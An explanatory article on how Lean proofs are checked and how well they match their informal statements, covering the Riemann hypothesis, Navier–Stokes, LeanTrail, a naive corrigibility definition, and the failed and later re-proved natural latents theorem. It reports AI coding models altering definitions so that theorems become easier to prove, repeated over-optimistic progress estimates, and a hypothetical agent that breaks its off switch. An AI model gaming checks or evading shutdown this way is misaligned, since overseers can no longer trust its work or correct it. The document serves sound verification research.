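| Compiling the code | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| Rebuilding it on an isolated machine | The export, about 61.6 billion bytes, was identical |
| nanoda, on the whole export | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, on the whole export | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted, after Sutherland raised a computation limit for five files |
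| Official kernel | Accepted every file separately; two further checks were still running on 22 November |

Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero". That seems fair. A mistake would have had to get past several programs written by different people, at least one of which has itself been proved correct. The short statement had also been public in Mathlib well before Alpöge used it.

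Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

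### A verified answer to which question?

Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth for ever or can break down after a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a forced version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity reports that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results the same day, but held back one about a variant of Navier–Stokes because its Lean verification had not finished.

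The forced claim is that some starting flow and some force together lead to a breakdown. The unforced claim is that a breakdown can happen with no force. A proof of the unforced claim would also prove the forced one, but the reverse doesn't hold, since the fluid might break down only because of the force.

The Clay Institute's official description, by Charles Fefferman, allows a suitably smooth force in a proof of breakdown and requires zero force only in a proof that flows always stay smooth. By that wording, a forced breakdown could count as a full solution if it meets Fefferman's conditions, but it would leave open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. ENTER.CO describes OpenAI's result as solving part of the problem.

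Lean can't settle this disagreement. Both sides could accept every line of the proof, and Comparator could confirm that the proved statement matches the one in a challenge file. They would still have to agree on what to put in that file, as mathematicians already had for the Riemann Hypothesis.

### Comparing a whole paper with its Lean version

Reviewers have only one statement to check for a famous conjecture, but a research paper may contain dozens of definitions, lemmas and theorems. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that looks for each item in a paper in the Lean project.

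For each item, a search program picks 20 candidates from the project, and a language model judges whether any of them is equivalent to the paper's version or only partly matches it. A separate program checks everything the candidate depends on for a `sorry`. The language model isn't given the result of this check, so even if it misjudges a match, it can't make an unfinished proof count as complete.

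Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three mathematical projects. Two people who know Lean first agreed on the right label for each item:

| Label | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized | Equivalent statement with a complete proof | 7 |
| Statement only | Equivalent statement, proof not known to be complete | 5 |
| Partial | A Lean statement or written plan that differs in a way that matters | 23 |
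| Blueprint only | In the project's written plan but not in Lean | 13 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 50 |

One of the partial matches was a theorem about sets of whole numbers up to N in which no three members are evenly spaced. The paper bounds the size of such a set using a constant c that must work for every set and every N, but the Lean version let c depend on both. That leaves almost nothing to prove, because for any one set a small enough c makes the bound true. This is the same kind of mistake as swapping the quantifiers in `best_action`, but it occurred in a serious research project.

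LeanTrail labelled 91.8% of the items correctly with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a tool that called every item missing would score 51%. The kinds of error matter more. With Gemini, 17.9% of the items that LeanTrail reported as formalized were not. With GPT-6 Sol, none of those reports were wrong, but LeanTrail recognized only about half of the formalized items, often because of harmless differences such as a rounded threshold. GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are much safer for an audit, although seven formalized items are too few to show how reliable either model is. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm any item labelled as formalized before relying on it.

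A theorem in a large project may depend on thousands of other definitions and lemmas, but most of them can't affect what it means, so a person checking the statement doesn't need to read them. *Lean Atlas* includes an algorithm, Lean Compass, that finds the ones that can affect the meaning. It starts from the main theorem and follows every term in its statement, then everything in each definition it reaches. It ignores anything that appears only in a theorem's proof, because the kernel has already checked the proof and its contents can't change what the theorem means. Lean Compass also lists every axiom the project adds, and it treats Mathlib as already checked.

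Lean Compass cut the number of items to check from 1,963 to 5 for the main theorem in the project on Carleson's theorem, which concerns Fourier series. Across three projects that consist mostly of proofs, the average reduction was between 94% and 99%. In a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions, it was only 27.3%, and for one theorem the tool removed one of nine items. Yanahama and Sannai counted items, not reading time, so five difficult definitions could take longer to check than fifty simple ones.

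### Why this is harder in alignment theory

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof could make it much easier for people to oversee AI systems. To trust a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a person only has to check that one short statement is right, because Lean's kernel checks the hundreds of pages of proof. This reasoning works well for Fermat's theorem because its statement uses little more than whole numbers and powers, which all readers understand in the same way.

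In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow argued that it is much harder to verify a claim that Lean has checked a lemma from a preprint than a similar claim about a well-known conjecture. He thinks an average referee will struggle to confirm that the lemma's formal and informal versions match. The Lean community's guide likewise requires an expert to confirm any statement that isn't already in Mathlib. Nearly every theorem in alignment theory is more like the preprint lemma than the well-known conjecture. Mathlib has no definition of "aligned" or "corrigible", and a Lean expert can't supply one, because alignment researchers don't agree on what the words should mean.

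Take corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Someone might try to define it like this:

```lean
def Corrigible {History : Type}
    (possible pressed off : History → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ h, possible h → pressed h → off h
```

A history is a complete course of events. `possible` marks the histories that the agent's behaviour allows, `pressed` those in which someone presses the off switch, and `off` those in which the agent shuts down. So the agent is corrigible if it shuts down whenever someone presses the switch. That sounds reasonable until someone tries a sanity-check lemma:

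```lean
example {History : Type} (possible pressed off : History → Prop)
    (never : ∀ h, possible h → ¬ pressed h) :
    Corrigible possible pressed off :=
  fun h hp hs => absurd hs (never h hp)
```

Under this definition, an agent counts as corrigible if nobody ever manages to press its switch. An agent would qualify if it broke the switch before anyone could press it, or if it locked everyone out of the room. Any theorem that uses this definition could be accepted by Comparator and every kernel and still be useless to someone who wants to switch the agent off.

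An obvious repair is to require that the agent not interfere with the switch. This requires a definition of interference, perhaps one that compares what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for an agent that is already driving a car. Researchers could reasonably disagree about each choice. Sutherland could test the formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis against its known equivalents, but corrigibility has no equivalents that researchers accept. Researchers can at least collect examples, such as the agent that breaks its switch, and prove that a proposed definition classifies them correctly.

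The checking tools can still help once people have chosen a definition. Researchers have already used Comparator on a theorem about natural latents, which are variables that account for the dependence between other variables. But LeanTrail checks Lean code against the paper, so if the paper's definition of corrigibility had the flaw above, a Lean definition that copied it would count as a perfect match. Lean Compass would list the definition for a person to review, but that person would have to think of the broken switch.

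## Natural latents: a published proof that failed

The term "natural latent" has an exact definition in three short formulas, whereas researchers disagree about what "corrigible" should mean. John Wentworth and David Lorell have spent several years proving theorems about natural latents. In August 2025 they published a proof of a theorem that much of their later work was going to depend on. In October, two other researchers showed that the theorem was false.

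### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

Two agents, Alice and Bob, can watch the same environment and make the same predictions about it, yet think about it in quite different terms. One could be a person and the other an AI system. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

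In their setup the agents observe two things, X and Y, and each agent explains them with a latent, a variable that it doesn't observe directly. X and Y might be the detailed states of two distant chunks of a gas, and the latent Λ might be its temperature. A natural latent meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X and Y tell nothing more about each other once Λ is known:

I(X;Y|Λ) = 0

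Here I(X;Y|Λ) is the conditional mutual information, the amount that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Λ. The other condition, redundancy, is that X alone reveals as much about Λ as X and Y together do, and so does Y alone:

I(Λ;X|Y) = 0 and I(Λ;Y|X) = 0

Temperature nearly satisfies both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium gives a good estimate of it, and given the temperature, distant chunks are nearly independent. Real cases are almost always approximate, so the theorems allow each of the three quantities to be as large as a small error ε.

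A stricter, deterministic version requires that X and Y each determine Λ on their own, so H(Λ|X) = 0 and H(Λ|Y) = 0, where H(Λ|X) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about Λ once X is known. A comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates the difference with a cold room that fogs the mirror and gives a person goosebumps. If both happen at about the same temperature, someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from their skin, so temperature passes the looser test, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic. Temperature fails the strict test because a foggy mirror doesn't give a reading in degrees, but "colder than the fogging point" passes both.

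In the strict version, assume that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it can be computed from X alone or from Y alone. Bob's latent makes X and Y independent, so it must determine anything they have in common, including Alice's latent. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X itself, because X and Y are independent given X, so Alice's latent must be a function of X. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of Y.

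The looser, stochastic version gives a messier guarantee. In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell had to assume that the two agents' latents are related only through what both agents observe. They also had to allow for noise, since Alice could attach an irrelevant coin flip to her latent and it would still count as natural. But requiring the strict, deterministic version might exclude cases that matter, so they wanted to show that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists too. They offered a bounty for a proof and spent most of four months on the problem themselves.

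### The resampling theorem

Their proof began by replacing the latent Λ with a tidier one, Λ′, whose value is drawn using only the probabilities that Y gives for Λ. This is called resampling. By construction, X adds no information about Λ′ once Y is known, so I(Λ′;X|Y) is exactly 0. It seems that X alone should still provide nearly all the available information about Λ′, because X and Y gave almost the same information about Λ, so drawing from the probabilities that Y gives shouldn't change much.

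Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) claimed to prove this. If I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X) are both at most ε, and every combination of values has some positive probability, then

I(Λ′;Y|X) ≤ 9ε

All these errors are averages of a quantity called the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from another distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

KL divergence is the average extra surprise of someone who believes Q when the truth is P. For example, I(Λ;X|Y) is the average divergence between the distribution of Λ given both observations and its distribution given Y alone. KL divergence is awkward to work with because, unlike a distance, it can be small from P to Q and from Q to R but very large from P to R. Wentworth and Lorell's proof avoids this problem in three steps.

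They first scale all the errors down. They define Γ to equal Λ with probability s and otherwise take a fixed value that carries no information. A few lines of algebra show that every error for Γ is exactly s times the error for Λ, both before and after resampling. So if some distribution broke the bound, another would break it by the same factor with arbitrarily small errors. It would then be enough to prove the bound for small errors.

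Next they replace KL divergence with an approximation for small errors:

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)²

The right-hand side is twice the squared Euclidean distance between the points with coordinates √P and √Q. The proof writes the remainder as o(δ³), where δ = √P − √Q, and drops it.

The rest of the proof is elementary geometry. It goes in three steps from the probabilities of Λ given Y to those given both observations, then to those given X, and finally to the probabilities of Λ′ given X. The assumptions make the average length of each of the first two steps at most √(ε/2). The same bound holds for the third step, because each of its endpoints is an average over Y, and averaging two sets of points in the same way can't move them further apart. The total distance is therefore at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring that and doubling it gives 9ε.

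Jeremy Gillen commented on the post that the scaling step felt "like magic" and made him suspicious. Everything else made sense to him.

### Where the proof breaks

Some weeks later, Gillen and Alfred Harwood were working through the proof as part of a project at Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. The scaling step turned out to be correct. Gillen explained in a comment under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that the problem is the approximation, which can't be trusted after that kind of scaling.

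His example has two outcomes. P gives them probabilities zp and 1 − zp, and Q gives them zq and 1 − zq. Shrinking z makes both distributions put nearly everything on the second outcome, so the divergence between them shrinks too. That is also what the scaling step does to most of the probabilities. With p = 1 and q = 0.01 the numbers are:

| z | KL divergence | Approximation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
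| 0.1 | 0.3666 | 0.1672 | 2.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.03620 | 0.01625 | 2.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.003616 | 0.001620 | 2.23 |

For small z, the divergence is about z(p ln(p/q) − p + q), or 3.615z, and the approximation is about 2z(√p − √q)², or 1.62z. Both go to zero with z, but the approximation never becomes more accurate than it was at the start. A small enough q makes it arbitrarily bad, because the divergence grows without limit as q shrinks while the approximation stays below about 2z.

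The approximation truncates a series in powers of δ/√P, which is safe only if δ/√P is small. For the first outcome, z cancels and δ/√P equals (√p − √q)/√p, which is 0.9 whatever z is. Wentworth and Lorell first replied that this might not be fatal, because the series is also multiplied by P, which goes to zero. It does, but the terms they kept go to zero at the same rate, so the dropped terms never become negligible relative to them. By their next update, they were more convinced that the problem was serious. The approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1, and scaling down does not bring it closer.

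### The theorem is false too

The proof was broken, and the theorem was also false. Gillen and Harwood gave a distribution for which the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors, while the theorem allowed at most 9 times. A broken proof can still have a true conclusion, as with the gap that LeanMarathon repaired in a paper on an Erdős problem.

A bigger constant wouldn't have helped. Wentworth and Lorell pushed the parameters in the counterexample's code to extremes and found that the ratio kept growing. Gillen and Harwood then worked out another family of counterexamples in which the ratio goes to infinity.

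A distribution with three likely cells and five very unlikely ones is enough to see what goes wrong:

| X | Y | Probability with Λ = 0 | Probability with Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 1 | the rest, just under 1/2 | 10⁻⁹ |

The original errors are about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ for I(Λ;X|Y) and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for I(Λ;Y|X). After resampling from Y, I(Λ′;Y|X) is about 2.25 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 12 times the larger original error.

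Almost all of the increase comes from the third row, where the original Λ is 1 only once in 31 times. Λ′ depends on Y alone, and when Y = 0 it is 1 almost exactly half the time because of the first row. The same is therefore true in the third row. Given only that X = 1, the chance that Λ′ = 1 is about 3 in 10 million. Resampling has made a very improbable combination about 15 times as common, and KL divergence has no upper limit on how much an improbable outcome can add.

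If r × 10⁻⁸ replaces the 3 × 10⁻⁷ in that row, and all the tiny probabilities except the rest in the last row then shrink together, the factor approaches (r + 1)/2. For any constant proposed in place of 9, a large enough r makes the factor exceed it.

### How the error came to light

Gillen and Harwood found a counterexample to the theorem by searching numerically, and nobody used a proof assistant. They had read the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. They ran the search because they hoped to lower the constant 9 and first wanted numerical evidence that a smaller one was possible. When it produced a distribution that violated the theorem, one of them was sure this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in his code before he began to doubt the proof.

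That suspicion was reasonable, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. One of the later counterexamples uses probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰, and subtracting a number that small from 1 in floating point gives exactly 1. Gillen and Harwood switched to SymPy, a Python library that can handle expressions symbolically and calculate to as many digits as requested, and the counterexample still held. However, a later commenter in the same discussion complained that SymPy sometimes lost precision without warning.

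In the same discussion, Wentworth and Lorell say that their own searches had turned up similar distributions, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and that they had put these down to numerical error too. The post with the proof includes plots from a numerical search in which the worst case appeared to be about 8ε, and they expected to be able to lower the bound to 4ε. So the published numerical evidence seemed to support a false theorem, partly because they already believed the theorem when they decided which results to throw out.

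By then other work depended on the resampling theorem. A day after posting it, Wentworth and Lorell had used it to prove that an approximate deterministic natural latent exists whenever an approximate stochastic one does, and said they expected this result to be foundational for nearly all their later work on the subject. The post that introduced *Natural Latents* said that, because of this result, the paper could use the strict definition without losing generality. That post now carries an update saying that the proof had "a fatal flaw". The paper's own theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't use resampling and still stands, but there is no longer any assurance that the strict definition covers enough cases. While they were investigating, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory at over 80%.

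### The step that Lean would have refused

Lean would very probably have stopped this proof at the approximation. On paper, o(δ³) can stand for a leftover without anyone saying what is held fixed while δ shrinks. In Lean the author would have had to choose between two statements, where `KL` is the divergence and `approx` the formula that replaces it:

```lean
-- true for a fixed, strictly positive P on finitely many outcomes
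∀ η > 0, ∃ t > 0, ∀ Q, KL P Q < t →
  |KL P Q - approx P Q| ≤ η * KL P Q

-- what the proof needs
∀ η > 0, ∃ t > 0, ∀ P Q, KL P Q < t →
  |KL P Q - approx P Q| ≤ η * KL P Q
```

Both statements say that the approximation reaches any desired accuracy once the divergence drops below some threshold t. In the true statement, t may depend on P. But the scaling step changes P, so the proof needs one threshold that works for every P, which means a bound on the leftover that is uniform in z. No such threshold exists, because in Gillen's example the approximation misses about 55% of the divergence however small z is. The second statement therefore fails even for η = 1/2. As in the trivial version of `best_action`, a quantifier was in the wrong place, but here the error was inside the proof, where the kernel would have rejected it.

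Lean still wouldn't have shown that the theorem was false. The unproved step would have looked like a routine fact from calculus, so it would have been tempting to leave a `sorry` there. The numerical search was a less reliable way to find errors, but it produced a counterexample.

### Changing the measure of error

The first attempt at a repair kept KL divergence. With help from a language model, Wentworth and Lorell considered changing the original distribution so that the latent depends on one observation alone, then changing the result so that it depends on the other alone. They proved that the final distribution's divergence from the original is at most the sum of the two original errors. This does not replace the result they had lost, because it averages the surprise using the original probabilities, and the resampling theorem needs an average over the resampled ones. In the third row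 of the table, the original Λ produces the surprising value once in 31 times and Λ′ produces it half the time, so a bound on the first average does little to limit the second.

On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a version of the resampling theorem that holds, with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, M = (P + Q)/2:

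JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so a rare outcome can't dominate the total. For the distribution in the table, resampling multiplies the larger Jensen–Shannon error by about 2.3, compared with nearly 12 for KL divergence.

The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, for large errors as well as small ones, so Lorell could add distances much as the old proof did, without scaling down or approximating. If the two redundancy errors and the mediation error are all at most ε, then after resampling, one redundancy error is 0 and the other two errors are at most (2√ε + √ε)² = 9ε. The new theorem has the same constant as the old one and, unlike the old one, also covers mediation.

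The new version is a real theorem, but it uses Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL divergence. KL divergence measures how much worse predictions are, on average, when they are based on the wrong distribution, and Wentworth and Lorell had used it in nearly all their earlier work. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how well a single sample reveals which of two distributions it came from, but Lorell thought it looked somewhat ad hoc and wasn't sure they should switch everything over to it. The new version also didn't restore the larger theorem about deterministic natural latents, which they had stated in terms of KL divergence. That theorem stayed open until Lorell announced a Lean proof in August 2026.

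## Natural latents: the theorem re-proved in Lean

On 11 August 2026, about a year after publishing the proof that failed, Lorell announced a new proof in Lean, which he had produced with language models. The old post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, now links to it. Under the new theorem, an approximate deterministic natural latent exists whenever an approximate stochastic one does. Lorell published no version in ordinary mathematical language, and he told readers that he hadn't gone through the proof's internals very carefully.

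*Approximately deterministic natural latents* uses a biased die to show why deterministic latents are worth having. The die's bias is a natural latent between the first 1,000 rolls and the next 1,000, and either batch is enough to estimate it reasonably precisely. This makes the latent essentially unique, whereas a stochastic latent can always include an irrelevant coin flip.

Uniqueness follows from a short inequality. Let Γ be a function of X and Y, and let L be any other latent:

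H(Γ|L) ≤ I(X;Y|L) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y)

The left side is the uncertainty about Γ that remains once L is known. If X and Y each nearly determine Γ, and L accounts for nearly everything X and Y have in common, then all three terms on the right are small, so L nearly determines Γ. Two deterministic natural latents therefore nearly determine each other. The inequality also gives Alice an approximate version of the guarantee she wanted from Wentworth and Lorell. She can translate her concept into Bob's terms if it is a deterministic natural latent and his latent mediates between X and Y.

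### One constant for every pair of variables

The new theorem states that there is a single number C with the following property. For any two variables X and Y with finitely many values, and any joint distribution, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) ]

for every latent Λ. The first term on each side is the mediation error, and the others are redundancy errors. Those on the left count all the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one variable, while those on the right count only the part that the other variable would remove.

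A pair of coins shows how the terms trade off. X is a fair coin, and Y is a copy of X, flipped with probability 0.1. The table gives the errors in bits for three functions of X and Y and for one random latent. When the coins agree, the random latent takes their shared value 96% of the time, and when they disagree, it is a fair coin toss.

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, given X | Redundancy, given Y | Total |
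|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5310 | 0 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |
| "Both coins are heads" | 0.0072 | 0.2345 | 0.2345 | 0.4762 |
| Random latent | 0.0589 | 0.1049 | 0.1049 | 0.2687 |

No function of X and Y has a lower total error than the copy. If we put the four possible outcomes at the corners of a square, so that neighbouring corners differ in one coin, each side along which a function changes value adds half of 0.4690 to the redundancy errors. A function that isn't constant changes value along at least two sides, because going round the square brings it back to its starting value, so its redundancy errors add up to at least 0.4690. The best function therefore has 0.4690/0.2687, or about 1.75, times the total error of the random latent, and C can't be smaller than that.

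The sum form allows all of Γ's error to be in one place, as with the copy of X, whose only error is that someone who sees only Y has to guess X. "Both coins are heads" spreads the error out, so its largest single error is half as big, though its total is slightly higher. When all the errors are tiny, it hardly matters whether the theorem bounds their sum or the largest one. If each of Λ's three errors is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each of Γ's errors is at most 3Cε. Lorell calls the new statement stronger than the one he first aimed at, but switching between the two bounds changes the constant by at most a factor of three.

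The sum form also lets Γ mediate worse than Λ does, provided it makes up the difference elsewhere. This turns out to be essential.

In Lean, with the definitions left out, a statement of this kind has the following shape:

```lean
∃ C : ℝ, ∀ (m n : ℕ) (P : Joint m n), ∃ Γ : Fin m × Fin n → ℕ,
  ∀ Λ : Latent P, detError P Γ ≤ C * stochError P Λ
```

Because `∃ C` comes before `∀ P`, the same constant must work for every distribution. If the order were reversed, each distribution could have its own constant, and almost nothing would be left to prove. A large enough C would work wherever the best stochastic error is above zero, and researchers had already settled the case where it is exactly zero.

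The size of C matters too. Suppose Alice's stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits and Bob's latent mediates perfectly. The two inequalities guarantee that Bob's latent leaves at most 0.001 × C bits of uncertainty about Γ. With C = 2, the bound is 0.002 bits, which is close to certainty. With C = 1771, the bound is 1.771 bits, which doesn't constrain a yes-or-no concept at all, since such a concept contains at most one bit.

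### What people had managed by hand

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who had found the flaw in the 2025 proof, then tried to prove the theorem themselves. They worked on it part-time for several months without producing a proof, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

They began with the two simplest latents, the constant and the copy. Both exist for every distribution, so some deterministic latent always has a total error no higher than the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). The theorem would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum.

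A comment under their post shows why this can't work in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error. But I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are each k bits, so the errors for the constant and the copy both grow without bound as k increases. A proof has to find the shared half, or its counterpart in a messier distribution.

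Gillen and Harwood's other idea was to write a random latent as a mixture of deterministic ones and compare the errors. KL divergence is convex, so the error of a mixture is at most the average of the errors of its parts. They needed an inequality in the opposite direction. Versions exist, but the ones they tried gave a ratio that grew without limit in extreme cases.

They had more success with two binary variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, like the pair of coins. They noticed a pattern in the best latents from a computer search, which left one unknown parameter that Mathematica could solve for exactly. The answer is a root of a degree-six polynomial. They showed that no small change to this latent improves it, but they did not rule out a completely different latent being better, so they call the result "almost" a proof. The worst ratio in this case is about 1.82. It occurs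 when the second coin is flipped about 11% of the time, where the constant and the copy are equally good.

Searches over other binary distributions found nothing worse, and searches over variables with three values each gave ratios of around 1.79. Gillen and Harwood considered this moderately strong evidence that the theorem was true. They wrote in January 2026 that the problem was a good test case and that an automated theorem prover might solve it "in the next year or two"; it was solved seven months later.

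### A month with language models

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using leading language models to formalize the problem and prove it in Lean. This produced a complete proof with C = 1771. He didn't try to explain where that number came from, partly because he expected to replace it soon. In 2025 he and Wentworth had thought they had a constant of 9 for the resampling step, and his numerical tests suggested that the true value of C was about 1.84.

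Another researcher had tried nearly the same thing with Anthropic's Claude Fable and failed. He prompted the model for about two weeks while doing other work and got a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant. He didn't trust it, so he pushed the model to formalize it. He gave up after another week of repeated estimates that only a couple more sessions were needed. The model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and he couldn't tell how much of the argument was valid.

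Lorell hadn't checked his proof closely, but he didn't have to, because Lean's kernel had accepted it. For three weeks, the second researcher had a possible proof that neither he nor the model could confirm or rule out. The two attempts don't show which way of working is better, since the models and methods differed and each was tried once.

### Checking that it was the right theorem

Lorell still had to convince people that the models had proved the intended statement. One reader had a group of OpenAI and Anthropic models look for exploits in the Lean code and compare its statement with the theorem in the post. The models found no problems. Another reader pointed out that this is weaker evidence than it seems, even if the models aren't conspiring, because reading text written by an AI system that was trying to cheat might make the models checking it more likely to cheat too.

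In a grant proposal on Manifund, a fundraising site, a mathematician reports that Claude Code has occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. The mathematician wants to formalize results from AI safety by writing all the definitions and statements without AI help, adding sanity-check lemmas, and leaving most of the proofs to AI systems. Comparator would then check that each proof matches its human-written statement. The proposal notes that this works best when statements are short compared with their proofs.

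The natural latents theorem fits that description well. Before Lorell's announcement, another researcher had already done the human part, independently writing a formal version of the conjecture without AI. After the announcement, a small amount of connecting code was enough to derive this version from Lorell's theorem, and the result passed when the researcher ran it through Comparator.

This is much better evidence than another reading of Lorell's file would have been. If his statement had misplaced the constant or included an extra assumption, the independent version would very probably not have followed from it. Readers don't need to trust the connecting code, because the kernel checks it too. Two people could still have made the same mistake separately, or the independent version could be weaker than it looks. But its author wrote it to state the same conjecture, and another reader who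 went through Lorell's own definitions also thought they were correct.

### Bringing the constant down

Within weeks, other people were using language models to lower the constant from 1771. One used Claude Fable to reduce it to 698 and submitted the change to Lorell's project. Another participant then had Claude Opus 5 rebuild the project from a clean copy. All 8,734 build jobs succeeded, there was no `sorry`, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

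The model also found that the constant 698 appeared in an internal theorem, while the two theorems the project offered for use elsewhere still had 1771. Both constants were correct, and connecting them was presumably a small job. But anyone who relied on the announcement and the successful build to cite the main theorem for a constant of 698 would have cited something nobody had yet proved in that form. A successful build confirms the theorems as written, but doesn't check whether the announcement describes them accurately.

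A later improvement brought the constant down to 96, and its author thought single digits were not far off.

Other people looked for lower bounds on C by searching for distributions in which every deterministic latent does badly. The searches by Lorell and by Gillen and Harwood had both stopped at a little over 1.8. Lorell's figure of 1.838 had turned up so often in his tests that he thought it was roughly the true value. One participant doubted this and found that C must be at least 1.948. The true value could still be anywhere from 1.948 to 96.

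Numerical searches had therefore misled people about this problem twice, by seeming to support a false theorem in 2025 and by suggesting a constant that was too low in 2026. Gillen and Harwood had warned that a search easily gets stuck as the number of values grows, because many latents are far from the best even though no small change improves them. That makes it hard to say how much further the lower limit will rise.

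### A stronger version that is false

One researcher didn't like the sum in the theorem. He wanted to show that for any stochastic latent Λ, there is a function Γ that mediates at least as well as Λ and whose redundancy errors are at most a constant times those of Λ. This would rule out the trade that the sum allows, making the theorem more useful to anyone who can't accept worse mediation.

Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which another participant posted. It uses the same pair of coins, where Y differs from X with probability 0.1. The stochastic latent Λ reveals X with probability λ = 0.01, decided by an independent random draw, and is otherwise blank. Almost all the time it reveals nothing, so its errors are close to those of the constant latent:

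- The mediation error is 0.99 × 0.5310, or 0.5257 bits.
- The redundancy error given Y is 0.01 × 0.4690, or 0.00469 bits.
- The redundancy error given X is 0, because Y adds nothing about Λ to someone who already knows X.

The function Γ may have a mediation error of at most 0.5257 bits. A constant function has an error of 0.5310 bits, slightly over the limit. Every other function changes value along at least two sides of the square, so its redundancy errors add up to at least 0.4690 bits. The copy of X is the best choice because its redundancy errors add up to exactly 0.4690 bits and its mediation error is zero. Its redundancy error is 100 times that of Λ.

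In general the ratio is 1/λ, so no constant can bound it as λ approaches 0. The researcher agreed that his version was false.

The counterexample doesn't affect the original theorem. Λ has a total error of 0.5304 bits, and the copy has a lower total error of 0.4690 bits. The counterexample also depends on the constant being ruled out because its mediation error is very slightly higher than Λ's. If Γ's mediation error may exceed Λ's by any fixed amount, however small, the constant qualifies once λ is small enough, and its redundancy error is zero. If Γ may have up to twice the mediation error of Λ, this family of examples can't push the ratio above 2.

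This happens because a random latent can mix the copy and the constant in any proportion, for example by behaving like the copy 1% of the time and like the constant the other 99%. A function can't do this, because there are only finitely many essentially different functions of two coins and none of them lies between the constant and the copy in this way. The sum form works because it doesn't require an exact match to a compromise.

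Claude Opus 5 also proposed a stronger version that this example doesn't refute. It multiplies the mediation errors on both sides by a weight w, which reflects how much someone cares about mediation, and requires one constant that works for every w. Lorell's theorem already covers w = 1. For other weights, it gives a constant that grows in proportion to w, or to 1/w when w is below 1, so it doesn't settle whether a single constant works for all weights. The researcher who had wanted fixed mediation was also considering a weaker version of his own.

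This useful mathematical exchange involved no Lean. The counterexample is short enough to check by hand, and people learned more from it about why the theorem has the form it does than they had from the machine-checked proof.

### More than two variables

Two observed variables are enough to define a natural latent, but most real concepts show up in many variables. A room's temperature, for example, affects the mirror, a person's skin, the window and the thermostat. Claude Opus 5 had warned that the proof of the 698 bound relied on tools made for two variables, including a measure of how strongly any function of X can correlate with any function of Y. Another researcher nevertheless obtained a Lean proof for any number of variables, mainly with GPT-5.6. The constant in that proof depends on the number of variables.

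With more than two variables, redundancy can be strong or weak, as a comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains. A latent is strongly redundant if each variable alone nearly determines it. It is weakly redundant if all the variables except one nearly determine it, whichever one is left out. With two variables these conditions are the same, because leaving one out means the other must nearly determine the latent alone.

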